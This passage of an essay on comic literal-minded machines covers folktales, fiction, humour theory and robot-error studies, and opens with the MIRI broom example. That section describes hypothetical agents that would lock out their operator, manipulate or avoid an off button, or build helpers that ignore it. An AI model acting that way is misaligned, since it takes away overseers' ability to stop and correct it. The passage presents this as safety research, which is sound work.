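But the broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full. There may be a slow leak, or "full" may mean a little above the brim. So it has to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score weighted by how likely each outcome is. With scores of 1 and 0, this average equals the probability that the cauldron is full. Soares imagines a broom that is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full and still has time and buckets to spare. Another bucket might raise that probability slightly, while stopping would not.

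To keep the arithmetic simple, the table assumes that each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt. The last column shows the result if the broom also loses 0.0001 of a point for every bucket it carries.

| Extra bucket | Probability of "full" afterwards | Gain from this bucket | Gain after a cost of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 99.95% | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 2nd | 99.975% | 0.00025 | 0.00015 |
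| 3rd | 99.9875% | 0.000125 | 0.000025 |
| 4th | 99.99375% | 0.0000625 | −0.0000375 |
| 10th | 99.9999% | 0.000001 | −0.000099 |

If there is no penalty for carrying a bucket, the broom keeps fetching water because each extra bucket adds some gain, however small. Adding the penalty makes it stop after three extra buckets, since the penalty for the fourth would be larger than the gain.

The penalty per bucket doesn't need to be exact. If the cauldron takes twenty buckets to fill, any penalty between 0.0005 and just under 0.05 makes the broom fill the cauldron and then stop, as Mickey wanted. Below that range, the broom carries at least one bucket too many. Above it, the total penalty for twenty buckets exceeds the reward for a full cauldron, so the broom carries none.

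A penalty for buckets covers only buckets. The broom could also raise its chances by locking the apprentice out of the room, which uses no water and so incurs no penalty. The designer would have to penalize that too, along with everything else the broom might do that he would mind. Yudkowsky's partial list of what a person's own scoring would include takes off ten points for a flooded workshop and a thousand or more if somebody dies, and adds 0.2 if the result is funny.

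Since nobody can finish such a list, Yudkowsky considers a general penalty for *impact*, meaning any change the robot makes to the world beyond filling the cauldron. The penalty could be the number of things an action disturbs. This works while the robot has a crude model of the world. But once its model includes the gravity that connects every particle to every other, every action counts as disturbing everything, so all actions carry the same penalty and it no longer affects the robot's choice.

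One could instead measure how much the world differs from one in which the robot did nothing. A robot that cured a patient's cancer would then have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway, because this would keep the death statistics the same as if it had done nothing.

The model explains how a modest goal can lead to unlimited effort, but the flood has another possible explanation. A pestle enchanted to fetch water over and over would ruin the house just as thoroughly without calculating anything. Once the cauldron overflowed, this simple machine would carry on at the same pace, while a clever optimizer would notice that a fortieth bucket achieves very little and look for something better to do, such as checking for leaks. By that test, Lucian's pestle and Disney's broom both look like the simple kind. Yudkowsky concedes that arguing from fiction is a fallacy, though he finds the outcome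 plausible for a robot with this utility function. Soares goes further and calls the film "pretty realistic" for a fictional portrayal of AI.

### When every correction causes the next mistake

In a large family of folktales, a master's corrections to his servant along the way make no difference. Folklorists file these stories as number 1696 in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther index (ATU), the standard catalogue of folktale plots, under the title "What Should I Have Said?" or "What Should I Have Done?"

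The English tale of Lazy Jack is a good example. Ashliman (2000) reprints it with many related tales in *folktales of Aarne-Thompson type 1696*. Jack's mother threatens to turn him out unless he earns his keep, so he hires himself out by the day. On the way home, he loses or spoils whatever he has earned. Each time, his mother tells him what he should have done, and he promises to do it next time.

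| Jack's pay | What he does with it | What his mother says he should have done |
|---|---|---|
| A penny | Loses it crossing a brook | Put it in his pocket |
| A jar of milk | Puts it in his pocket | Carried it on his head |
| A cream cheese | Carries it on his head | Carried it in his hands |
| A tomcat | Carries it in his hands | Tied it with a string and dragged it along |
| A shoulder of mutton | Drags it on a string | Carried it on his shoulder |
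| A donkey | Carries it on his shoulders | |

Each piece of advice in the right-hand column suits the load beside it, but Jack remembers it and faithfully applies it to the next load instead. If the farmer had paid him a penny two days in a row, Jack would have brought the second one home safely in his pocket, and his mother would have thought he had learned his lesson.

Schopenhauer's pedant relies on rules that usually hold, but each of Jack's rules comes from a single case, so almost anything he meets next will be an exception. It wouldn't help for his mother to explain that the purpose of the rule is to get each thing home in good condition, because Jack would still have to work out how to carry a tomcat, and he needs her advice because he can't do that himself.

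In other versions, the fool gets into trouble for what he says instead of what he does. In a German one, Michel's mother sends him to the village with the words "A hundred every day!" He shouts this at a funeral, and the pallbearers beat him. His mother says he should have wept and wrung his hands, so he does that at a wedding. After another beating, she tells him he should have danced and shouted for joy, and he does so in front of a burning house. She says he should have thrown a bucket of water, and next he meets a wagon full of beehives.

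In *Was hätte ich sagen (tun) sollen?*, an article for a German encyclopedia of folktales, Harlinda Lox observes that each instruction already sets up the next catastrophe. She traces the plot to a Buddhist text translated in 472 CE and reports variants from Europe, the Middle East, Mongolia, China, Indonesia, Africa and the Americas. People have evidently long known that a literal-minded helper is hard to correct.

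In most of these tales the fool doesn't understand, but Lox mentions an Icelandic version, recorded in 1707, in which the hero only pretends to be stupid. Like Hamlet, he does it to survive long enough to avenge his murdered father. He says the right words in the wrong places on purpose, so he would be a loophole-seeker in the sense used above, though his mistakes look just like Michel's.

The best-known American version, Sara Cone Bryant's story of Epaminondas (1907), caricatures a Black family in a way that later readers found racist. Its plot follows the usual pattern, with butter melting under the boy's hat and a puppy cooled in a brook, but it ends with a different sort of mistake. His mother leaves six pies to cool on the doorstep and warns him to be careful how he steps on them. He steps carefully in the middle of each one. This time he takes the warning literally rather than copying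 an earlier errand, which also gives the storyteller a way to end a chain that could otherwise go on forever.

### Small jobs that use up everything

In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), Arthur Dent is aboard a spaceship and wants a cup of tea. The ship's drinks machine has never managed to make one, so he explains at length how tea is made, covering leaves, boiling water, milk and silver teapots. The machine finds the problem so difficult that it asks the ship's main computer for help. While they work on it, an enemy ship attacks, and the computer has no capacity left to defend the ship. The crew survives only through outside help, and Arthur eventually gets some excellent tea.

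Unlike the broom, these machines stop once they have done the job. They go wrong because the order sets no limit on what they may use along the way. A penalty for using resources would help, but the designer would have trouble deciding how large to make it. On a quiet afternoon the ship's computer has plenty of spare capacity, and lending it to the drinks machine does almost no harm. During an attack, which is when Adams sets the scene, the lives of everyone on board depend on that capacity. A penalty fixed in advance would be wrong in one of those situations.

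The order sounds even smaller in "How the World Was Saved", a story from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's collection *The Cyberiad* (1965). The inventor Trurl builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter N, and his rival Klapaucius tests it by ordering Nothing. At first the machine stands idle, and Trurl claims that it has obeyed. Klapaucius insists that he ordered Nothing, which is different from not doing anything.

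The machine has been working on it all along, and things begin to disappear from the universe. In the English text on Lem.pl, the writer's official site, the machine tells Klapaucius that he has less than a minute left to exist and asks him to hurry up and admit that it is everything it was programmed to be.

The order has two literal readings. Trurl says the machine can obey by standing still, while Klapaucius says it has to get rid of everything that exists. Klapaucius defends the dangerous reading because he wants to win an argument with his colleague. It is hard to call the result a misunderstanding, since the machine does what he said he meant, though he hadn't thought about what that would be like.

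### Jobs that nobody can finish

*Silly Matt*, another tale in Ashliman's collection, contains an order that can't be carried out. Matt's mother tells him to wash the room with water "up to the fifth plank". He tries to fill the room to that height, but the water runs out whenever it rises above the fourth. He realizes he can't do it, so he gives up and moves on to his next task. When his mother comes home with his bride and lifts the latch, the water bursts through the doorway and almost carries them both off.

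A helper that can't give up is more dangerous. In a 2014 episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, the inventor Rick gives his family a box that produces a blue creature called Mr. Meeseeks, who carries out one request and then vanishes. Rick's son-in-law Jerry asks for help taking two strokes off his golf game, but the Meeseeks can't teach him. It uses the box to summon a second Meeseeks to help, who summons another, until there is a crowd of them, all in pain from existing too long. They reason that killing Jerry would take every stroke off his game, and they are besieging him in a restaurant when he finally produces a decent swing. Unlike the broom, a Meeseeks stops when its job is done, but because nothing else can release it, an impossible job makes it desperate.

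### How comic writers build the chain

Kant's formula doesn't fit this very well, since the apprentice expects water and gets it, then gets much more. In *Laughter*, Bergson describes a much closer pattern, which he compares to a snowball that grows as it rolls. In his example, a visitor rushes into a drawing room and knocks against a lady, who spills her tea over an old gentleman. The gentleman slips against a window, the glass falls on a policeman's head in the street below, and soon the whole police force is in uproar.

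Bergson held that people laugh at a mechanical arrangement in which each event pushes over the next, like toy soldiers in a row. In his view, the mismatch in size between a clumsy entrance and a police operation is funny only because it reveals this arrangement. This is part of his wider view that people laugh at life when it behaves like a machine. It also explains why a storyteller can't skip to the end. Unless the audience has seen how the spilled tea led to the accident, a policeman with glass on his head is only an injured man.

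Bergson thought the effect was even stronger when the chain led back to where it began. He cites Eugène Labiche's farce *An Italian Straw Hat*, in which a horse eats a lady's hat and the hero must drag a wedding party across Paris to find another exactly like it. The hat he finally tracks down turns out to be the one the horse ate.

In the drawing room, the trouble passes from one person to another, and everyone is only trying to stay upright. In the literal servant's chain, one character drives every step and has a reason for each. Improvised comedy performers have a method for building this sort of chain. Students at the Upright Citizens Brigade, an American comedy theatre and school, learn to look for the first unusual thing in a scene and then ask, "If this is true, what else is true?" They call the next, larger consequence *heightening*.

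The method works only if the performers keep everything else ordinary. Lazy Jack's one odd habit is to treat each load in the way that would have suited the one before. The rest of his story is ordinary, including the cat, which scratches as any cat would. If Jack also talked to the cheese, the listener would have two oddities to explain and would no longer know what to expect when the donkey appears.

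Expectation matters more here than a theory of humour based on surprise would suggest. By the time the baker pays Jack with a tomcat, the listener has heard Jack told to carry things in his hands and expects the cat to scratch him. In Suls's account, the listener finds the rule only after the surprise, but in a chain the audience knows it by the second or third step and applies it before the character does. The audience knows that the next errand will go wrong, but how it goes wrong still has to be unexpected, or the story would be dull.

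The audience also knows things that the servant can't notice. It sees that the tub is full and that the enemy ship has opened fire, while the broom deals only with water and the drinks machine only with tea. The master often knows less than he thinks. In Goethe's poem, the apprentice splits the broom with an axe, congratulates himself on a fine blow and says that he can breathe freely again. The next verse begins with a cry of woe, because both halves are getting to their feet.

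### How the chain ends

An escalating misunderstanding has no natural ending, so the storyteller usually has to bring one in from outside. In all three versions of the apprentice story, the master comes home and stops the chaos. Goethe's old sorcerer sends the brooms back to their corner with a few words. In another version, Pancrates turns both halves of the pestle back into wood, but then slips away from his apprentice, Eucrates, without warning.

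It would be more convenient if the order itself included a way to stop the broom, and the two MIRI talks discuss how to do this. Suppose the broom has an off button. It scores 1 for a full cauldron if nobody has pressed the button, and 1 for shutting down safely if somebody has. Shutting down is easier than filling the cauldron, so the broom might expect a score of 1 with the button pressed and only 0.999 without. It would then have a reason to trick Mickey into pressing the button. If shutting down looked harder, it would have a reason to keep him away from the button.

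The obvious fix is to adjust the shutdown score until the two scores are equal, in this case by subtracting 0.001. The broom then has no incentive to interfere with the button, but MIRI found that it also behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press it. It may let the button come unplugged, or build helpers that ignore it. In 2017 Soares reported that his field had found no way to combine the two scores that avoided all these problems.

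Yudkowsky also retells the scene with the many brooms in a way that suits this argument better than the film does. In his version, the first broom makes the others so that the cauldron will still get filled if the first is damaged. In the film, as in Lucian, the apprentice chops up the original with an axe, and the pieces become the copies. To build its own replacements, the broom would have to plan ahead, and nothing in the film suggests that it can.

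Some chains end because the servant finally succeeds, as the drinks machine and the Meeseeks do. Lazy Jack ends his by accident. As he staggers home under the donkey, he passes the window of a rich man's daughter who can neither hear nor speak and has never laughed. The doctors have said she won't speak until somebody makes her laugh. She laughs at the sight of him, is cured at once, and marries him.

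The fool fares worse in other versions. Lox notes that the tale seldom ends happily, and in a German version of 1560 the villagers burn him. In Ashliman's collection, a judge condemns one boy to death, a one-eyed man whips another until he dies, and in a Scottish version Jock drowns in a stream, tied up in a blanket with several hives of bees.

In Lem's story, unlike the others, somebody stops the machine, but too late to prevent lasting damage. Klapaucius screams that he takes it all back, and the machine halts, but by then most of the stars are gone, along with the gruncheons, the shupops and the zits. He begs it to put everything back, but it can make only things that begin with N, so nearly all of them are gone for good, and the night sky has been mostly empty ever since.

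## Why comic machines are deadpan

The apprentice shouts at his broom, and the broom goes to fetch another bucket. Most comic machines are this calm. The best-known theory linking laughter with machines makes it hard to explain why the calm is funny.

In *Laughter*, Bergson argued that people laugh at "something mechanical encrusted on the living". When a man running down the street trips and falls, Bergson thought, passers-by laugh because his legs kept making the same movement when he needed a different one. They would not laugh if they believed he had suddenly decided to sit down. Bergson also tells of customs officers who bravely rushed to help the passengers of a steamer wrecked off Dieppe, and began by asking them whether they had anything to declare.

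The runner and the officers are funny because they ought to be more flexible, but nobody expects a machine to be flexible. Bergson insists that only human things are comic. He says a landscape may be ugly but is never laughable, and people who laugh at a hat are laughing at the shape someone gave it. By this reasoning, a robot that behaves like a robot should not be funny.

The story of the customs officers would still be funny if a robot had asked the question, and a theory that fits the officers so well should also help explain why the robot is funny. That holds even if, as Steven Connor suggests in *Elan Mortel*, Bergson saw comic rigidity in so many places that it became something like a fixed idea of his own.

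### Taking the machine for a person

Bergson says objects can be funny only if they resemble people. A robot that answers in sentences resembles a person, so the audience expects it to pay attention to what is going on, as a person would, and laughs when it doesn't.

Viewers know that they are watching a robot, often because the story has just told them so. They can even know that it has no common sense and still be taken aback when it shows none. Bergson thought that imagination has its own logic, in which a red nose is a painted nose, however irrational that is, and viewers seem to respond to robots in the same way. Storytellers strengthen the illusion by making objects look more human. Lucian's magician dresses his pestle in clothes, and Disney's brooms have arms.

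In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), a person played a robot called Laundrobot, and participants laughed more often when it made errors. They were watching a human act mechanically, which is Bergson's original case, so the result may not carry over to a machine. The researchers suggest repeating the study with a robot arm.

### Laughing at whoever gave the order

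The remark about the hat suggests another answer. An order also comes from a person, who may have given it without thinking. *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild* describes a teenager who told a robot to say "Wow". Operators of this robot sometimes pressed the return key several times, and it repeated the phrase each time. The robot said "Wow, wow, wow, wow," and the operator, the user and a witness all laughed. Like Bergson's runner, the operator had failed to stop, and the robot had followed its instructions perfectly.

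This explains why it is satisfying to see Gilfoyle lose his code, or Klapaucius get the Nothing he insisted on, but it doesn't account for the many sensible orders that go wrong. Arthur Dent only wanted tea, and any human steward would have brought it without endangering the ship.

### A thing that behaves like a person

The painter and novelist Wyndham Lewis reversed Bergson's formula. In *The Meaning of the Wild Body* (1927), he traced the comic to "a thing behaving like a person". He imagined a sack of potatoes getting up and trundling down the street, and a cabbage reading Flaubert. He thought people were absurd too, since they are physical objects that read newspapers and smoke pipes. In his view, we suppose that people have minds and we are used to seeing them, so we don't laugh at them.

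On this view, the machine is funny because it shows signs of life. That removes the puzzle, but it also implies that a robot that serves tea correctly is as funny as one that pours it into a plant. That may be true the first time. But by Lewis's own reasoning, the effect should wear off as people get used to such robots, whereas a robot that pours tea into a plant would probably still get a laugh.

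The two theories explain the joke better together. When the teenagers' robot said "Wow" once, it was a thing behaving like a person, which is Lewis's explanation for why anyone expected good sense from it. By the fourth "Wow" it was plainly a mechanism again, and Bergson's theory explains why people laughed when it stopped showing good sense.

### What a straight face does

Buster Keaton, the silent-film comedian, rarely smiled on screen and could move with the precision of a machine. The critic Michael North argues in *Machine-Age Comedy* (2009) that modern machines gave comedy its stutters, tics and repetition. He thinks Keaton's films put people back on equal terms with the machines they built. Hilsabeck (2011), in *Machine-Age Comedy by Michael North*, finds this too cheerful. He says that in films such as *The Navigator*, Keaton's talent for acting like a machine keeps him from getting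 close to anyone.

Keaton's face doesn't settle the argument, because it gives viewers no cue about how to react. The kitchen robot's report that there have been no dirty dishes for forty minutes works in a similar way. If the robot winced, the audience would know that something had gone wrong and might feel sorry for it. If it chuckled, they would take it for a villain, like the gloating computer in a thriller. Because it uses the same voice it uses to report the weather, they have to notice for themselves that the guests have had no dinner. They also see that the robot doesn't hate anybody and isn't concerned with dinner.

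Bergson gives two reasons why this should help the joke. He thought laughter needs "a momentary anesthesia of the heart", and a robot in distress would arouse the audience's sympathy. He also thought comic characters are funnier the less they know themselves. If Molière's miser Harpagon saw the audience laughing at his meanness, he would at least try to hide it. Similarly, a robot that saw and understood the father's horror might put the plates back, which would end the scene before the trouble could grow.

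A straight face doesn't prove ignorance, though. Lewis describes a fat man who ran along an Underground platform and squeezed neatly through the closing doors. The other passengers were amused, which Lewis attributed to the cool look in the man's eye. The man seemed to know exactly how his body looked and to regard it as luggage.

Since the machine doesn't react, the people around it have to, and much of the comedy comes from watching them. People react to real robots too. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of robots outside the laboratory, found that users reacted to nearly 98 per cent of the robots' errors. When a robot carried on after an error and made things worse, people often reacted again, and their remarks tended to become more explicit. One of them explained, "I think it didn't press hard enough so it didn't puncture the pod."

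### Hymie, Robot Santa and the car

Hymie is a robot agent in *Get Smart*, an American spy comedy that ran from 1965 to 1970. He looks like a man in a suit. When the hero, Maxwell Smart, tells him to get a hold of himself, Hymie grasps each of his arms with the opposite hand.

Bergson describes this type of joke almost exactly when he says that a comic effect follows whenever somebody pretends to take a figurative expression literally, because this draws attention to the physical when the subject was moral. In one of his examples, a mother warns her son that gambling on the stock exchange is risky, since you win one day and lose the next. He says he will gamble only every other day. In the same way, Smart is talking about self-control, and Hymie takes it as an instruction about his arms.

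Unlike the son, Hymie isn't pretending. If the actor, Dick Gautier, had smirked, Hymie would have become a joker like Eulenspiegel. Because Gautier keeps a straight face, viewers can see that Hymie thinks he has done as he was told, though the programme also uses a laugh track to cue their laughter. Hymie's fault is also unusually easy to repair, since a dictionary of idioms could correct it, whereas nobody can list everything that a request for coffee leaves out.

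Robot Santa, from the cartoon *Futurama*, is a harder case. In the episode "Xmas Story" (1999), we learn that a company built him in 2801 to decide who had been naughty and who had been nice. A programming error set his standards too high, so he judges nearly everybody naughty and tries to kill them. The only main character who passes is Dr. Zoidberg, a lobster-like alien whom the others generally despise, and who gets a pogo stick.

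Suppose Santa gives everyone a mark for niceness out of 100, and his makers meant to set the pass mark at 50 but entered 99. A burglar with 10 and a nurse with 95 would both fail. Santa might still rank them correctly, and changing one number could fix him. That makes it hard to say the audience is laughing at whoever gave the order, since the engineers made their mistake two centuries before the story begins and never appear in it.

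Robot Santa in *Futurama* bellows threats and makes puns while he shoots. His victims are the deadpan ones, because they have got used to him. They tell Fry, a newcomer from the twentieth century, to be indoors before dark as if this were routine advice, and Fry is alarmed. Comedy evidently doesn't need a calm machine. The Meeseeks, for example, scream. But in this episode the humans are calm instead.

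In "The Ricks Must Be Crazy", a 2015 episode of *Rick and Morty*, Rick leaves his granddaughter Summer in his flying car and tells the car to keep her safe. When a man comes too close, the car slices him into cubes. Summer, horrified, tells it not to kill anyone, so it paralyses the next man. When she forbids it to hurt people physically, it torments a policeman with a living copy of his dead son. When she protests, the car replies in a pleasant, level voice that its job is to keep her safe, not happy, and it imitates her teenage way of talking. It evidently understands her and is indifferent to what she wants, whereas Hymie doesn't understand what people mean, but both speak in much the same tone.

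### Robots that make mistakes in the laboratory

Several experiments have tested how people respond to real robots that go wrong. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had 45 people, mostly students, talk to a small humanoid robot called NAO and then build things from Lego on its instructions. A researcher hidden behind a bookshelf controlled the robot. For 24 people it worked perfectly, and for the other 21 it made eight errors, such as falling silent for fifteen seconds, interrupting, or repeating a question six times.

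Afterwards the participants rated the robot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Faulty robot | Flawless robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 4.30 | 3.93 | 0.044 |
| Human-likeness | 1.97 | 2.33 | 0.109 |
| Intelligence | 3.33 | 3.23 | 0.723 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the errors made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the p-value for likability is below that limit, and only narrowly. A strict correction for testing three ratings would lower the limit to about 0.017. The researchers connect the result with the *pratfall effect*, an older finding that a capable person can become more attractive by making a blunder. They had also expected the errors to make the robot seem more human, but its human-likeness score was, if anything, lower.

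The videos show people smiling and laughing at the robot's errors. Usable recordings of 19 participants covered 152 errors, and the researchers counted 59 smiles and laughs. In one error, the robot told people to throw three Lego blocks on the floor. Seventeen threw them, two bent down and put them there, and nobody refused. Here the humans were the literal servants, but most of them laughed or glanced at the robot, which the researchers took as a sign that they knew the order was odd.

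Other studies disagree about whether errors make a robot more likable. TECOSA's *Robots Gone Wrong* (2023), a set of slides summarising the field, says that people typically like faulty robots more, though they rate them less reliable and may do worse at their own tasks. According to Mirnig and colleagues, Ragni and others found in 2016 that people enjoyed competing against a robot more when it made errors, but rated it less intelligent. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), however, people who worked with the same robot before, during and after a spell of malfunctions tended to rate it less likable during the spell. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017), a small study with the industrial robot Baxter, found no significant difference in how much people liked the robot when it was faulty. In *Improving of Robotic Virtual Agent's errors that are accepted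 by reaction* (2023), Tsumura and Yamada found that people felt less empathy for an on-screen agent after it made a mistake.

There is better evidence that people smile at robots' mistakes than that they like the robots that make them. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report, describes two video collections containing more than a thousand robot errors, in which people often smiled. People also smile when they are embarrassed, so not every smile is a sign of amusement.

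None of these experiments tests the comic pattern directly. A robot that repeats a question six times has broken down, whereas Hymie works perfectly but has the wrong idea. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) suggests that people treat such failures differently. Research on human error usually defines a slip as a good plan carried out clumsily, a lapse as a forgotten step, and a mistake as a bad plan carried out as intended. Participants bet on a robot before and after watching a video of it, and the researchers used the bets to measure how reliable the participants thought it was. The score fell by 3.40 points after a slip and 2.46 after a lapse, but by only 0.67 and 1.68 after two different mistakes. Literal compliance would be a mistake, the kind of failure that lowered the score least. The researchers call the evidence for a difference weak.

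*Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) provides evidence against deadpan. People found robots funnier and laughed more when the robots responded to their own errors with speech, and swearing tended to work best. The study used few types of error, and only a small group met the robot in person. The result still fits Lewis's theory well, since a robot that drops something and curses is a thing behaving like a person. It may apply less to literal-minded servants, because a robot has to register an error before it can swear at it, and Hymie doesn't realize he has made one when he holds his own arms.

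### Whether a level voice misleads

A critic might say that deadpan makes machines seem more human than they are. When a person calmly does something dreadful, others assume he knows what he is doing and doesn't care. Viewers who see a machine act just as calmly may picture a cold mind behind it, when there may be no mind.

There is some evidence that people read attitudes into machines. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, Edwards and Edwards (2022) found that participants attributed a robot speaker's behaviour to its underlying attitudes, just as they did with a human speaker, even though people had determined everything the robot did. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) describes a real exchange that could have come from a comedy. A man asks a dancing robot to tell him a joke. It says nothing, and two bystanders make excuses for it. Then the robot turns to the man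 and says that if he wants it to stop dancing, he should tell it to stop dancing. He does at once, everybody laughs, and one bystander says the robot is "trolling" him.

The argument for deadpan is that a flat manner gives viewers the least evidence of a motive, whereas a snarl suggests hatred and a grin suggests mischief. Viewers also infer motives from what the machine does. Mirnig and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Short and others in which a robot cheated at rock–paper–scissors. People thought the robot had malfunctioned when it announced a different hand from the one it had shown, but thought it was cheating on purpose when it changed its hand.

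A deadpan manner is a better defence against suspicions of malice than of mischief. Few viewers would think the kitchen robot hated the guests, but human jokers keep a straight face too, so a flat voice can easily sound like teasing. None of these studies compared a deadpan machine with an expressive one carrying out the same literal order, so the size of either effect is unknown.

The bystander who called it trolling had heard only one odd reply, but viewers of *Get Smart* see Hymie misunderstand many times without gaining anything, so he seems innocent. The car in *Rick and Morty* seems less innocent because it mimics Summer while refusing her, and even a level voice can't make that sound like a misunderstanding.

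## Why the same wish story can be a joke or a horror story

A comic Swedish folktale about a sausage and a classic English horror story about a monkey's paw have almost the same plot. In both, a visitor brings a married couple three wishes. The couple ask for something modest, make things worse with the second wish, and use the third to cancel the second.

The joke belongs to type 750A in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther index, and *Foolish Wishes* (Ashliman, 2002) includes versions from several countries. In the Swedish one, an old woman lends her brewing pan to a grand lady she doesn't know and gets three wishes in return. She means to wait for her husband and ask for a big farm and a box of money. But she has only sour milk and hard bread for his supper, and she sighs and wishes for the sausage she saw at her neighbour's. It appears on the table. Her husband comes in, loses his temper at the waste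 and wishes the sausage were sticking to her nose. It sticks, and he nearly pulls her head off trying to remove it. They use the third wish to get rid of it, then dance around the room.

W. W. Jacobs, who wrote *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), was better known in his lifetime as a humorist. In the story, Sergeant-Major Morris shows Mr and Mrs White and their grown-up son Herbert a monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three men. The first man's last wish was for death. Morris throws the paw on the fire, but Mr White snatches it out. At Herbert's suggestion, he wishes for £200 to clear the debt on the house. The next day, a visitor from Herbert's firm tells the Whites that their son has been killed by machinery at work. The firm admits no liability but offers them £200. After the funeral, Mrs White makes her husband wish Herbert alive again, and that night they hear knocking at the door.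 While she struggles with the bolt, he finds the paw and makes his last wish, and when she gets the door open, the road is empty.

| Step | The sausage | The monkey's paw |
|---|---|---|
| First wish | A sausage for supper | £200 |
| What it brings | The sausage, at once | £200 the next day, and Herbert's death |
| Second wish | The sausage on her nose | Herbert alive again |
| What it brings | She can't get it off | Something knocks at the door |
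| Third wish | The sausage gone | Never stated, but the knocking stops |
| At the end | They are as poor as before | They have £200 and no son |

In both stories the third wish cancels the second, so the endings differ because of the first. The old couple lose nothing in getting their sausage, and cancelling the second wish puts them back where they started. The Whites get their £200 because their son has died, and he is still dead after the second wish is cancelled.

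The wishes also hurt different people. The old woman has a ridiculous nose for a few minutes, and the husband who gave it to her has to undo it. Herbert dies, though he neither made the wish nor believed in it.

The reader also gets to know the Whites much better than the Swedish couple, who don't even have names. Jacobs describes a whole evening in the Whites' parlour. Mr White loses at chess and blames the state of the road. Herbert accompanies the wish with solemn chords on the piano and winks at his mother. When she asks whether her husband might wish her four pairs of hands, Morris grabs his friend's arm in alarm and the family laughs. Most of this could belong to a comedy until the visitor comes to the gate. On the day of the accident, Mrs White is looking forward to Herbert's next funny remarks.

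Her joke about the extra hands resembles a much older wish tale in Ashliman's collection. In the *Panchatantra*, an Indian book of fables, a tree spirit offers a weaver one wish. On his wife's advice, he asks for a second head and another pair of arms so that he can weave two cloths at once. His neighbours take him for a demon and beat him to death. His death is as great a loss as the Whites', but it is hard to feel much horror. The weaver's name means "the simpleton", and the teller reports his death in one sentence and goes straight to the moral. A bigger loss evidently isn't enough to turn a wish tale into horror.

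### Wrong and all right at once

Incongruity theory can't distinguish the joke from the horror story, because both grant a wish word for word and disappoint the wisher. Warren and McGraw (2016) argue in *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not* that incongruity alone, however it is defined, doesn't distinguish what is funny from what isn't.

Their own answer is *benign violation theory*. The version McGraw and Warren first tested in *Benign Violations* (2010) sets three conditions for humour. A person must see a violation, meaning anything that threatens his sense of how the world ought to be. He must see the situation as benign, or acceptable. And he must see both at once. A violation can seem benign because another norm permits it, because the onlooker doesn't care much about the norm it breaks, or because it is *psychologically distant*, meaning that it is far away, long ago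 or imaginary, or happens to a stranger.

A sausage on a woman's nose is a violation, but it does no lasting harm and it happens to somebody in a fairy tale. Herbert's death is also a violation, and nothing in the story makes it acceptable. The firm's visitor offers a norm that permits what happened, since the company owes nothing and is paying anyway, but his correctness only makes the scene worse.

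In McGraw and Warren's first experiment, 66 people on a university campus read short stories, each in an offensive and an ordinary version. In one, a dying father tells his son to do whatever he wishes with his ashes, and the son snorts them instead of burying them. The readers said they laughed at 44 per cent of the offensive versions and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones.

For the second experiment, an assistant watched 73 people read one version of the story about the son who snorts his father's ashes and noted who smiled or laughed. The readers then said whether they could see the son's behaviour as wrong, and whether they could see it as not wrong. Of those who said yes to both, 44 per cent had smiled or laughed, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. This matches the theory's central claim, but the readers answered after they had reacted to the story, so finding it funny may have led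 some of them to decide that the behaviour wasn't so wrong.

Two more of the experiments tested factors that also differ between the sausage and the paw, namely harm to the victim and how much the reader cares. In the first, 36 students read about a man using his kitten for sexual pleasure, and 61 per cent were amused if the kitten purred, against 28 per cent if it whined. In the second, 39 students read about a church that raffled off a large car. Of those who never went to church, 92 per cent were amused, against 62 per cent of the churchgoers, although about two-thirds of each group were disgusted. The groups were small, but in both experiments fewer readers were amused when a victim, or something they valued, was being harmed.

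### How distance changes the joke

In *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?*, McGraw, Warren and colleagues (2012) predicted that distance would make violations less threatening, so a tragedy would become funnier with distance, while a mishap would become less funny because it would lose what little threat it had.

The researchers first asked 70 people to recall either an incident that had grown funnier over time or one that had grown less funny. The incidents that had grown funnier were more severe, averaging 3.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.52 for those that had grown less funny. They then asked 87 students whether an accident would be funnier if it had happened yesterday or five years ago. Ninety-nine per cent chose five years ago for being hit by a car, but only 18 per cent did for stubbing a toe.

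In three further studies, people rated how funny something was from 0 to 5. In the first, 90 students read an online exchange in which a young woman learned that the texts she had been sending to a Haiti charity, thinking they were free, had each cost her money. The students imagined her once as a close friend and once as a stranger. The other two studies used photographs of a man with his finger poking out through his eye socket and a man with a frozen beard. In one, the researchers told 67 students that the pictures were real or that they were faked. In the other, they showed 350 people one of the pictures, either large, so that it looked close, or small, so that it looked far away.

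| What people judged | Near | Far | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving away $1,880 by accident | 2.18 (friend) | 2.65 (stranger) | below 0.05 |
| Giving away $50 by accident | 2.69 (friend) | 2.00 (stranger) | below 0.01 |
| Finger through the eye | 1.01 (real) | 1.50 (fake) | 0.14 |
| Frozen beard | 2.88 (real) | 2.22 (fake) | below 0.05 |
| Finger through the eye | 0.57 (large) | 0.90 (small) | 0.06 |
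| Frozen beard | 1.71 (large) | 1.33 (small) | below 0.05 |

All six differences are in the predicted direction, and in each study the contrast between the severe and the mild event is statistically significant. The evidence that distance makes mishaps less funny is stronger than the evidence that it makes horrible things funnier, because neither result for the finger is statistically significant by itself. Even with distance, the picture of the finger scored only 0.90 out of 5, which is close to "no".

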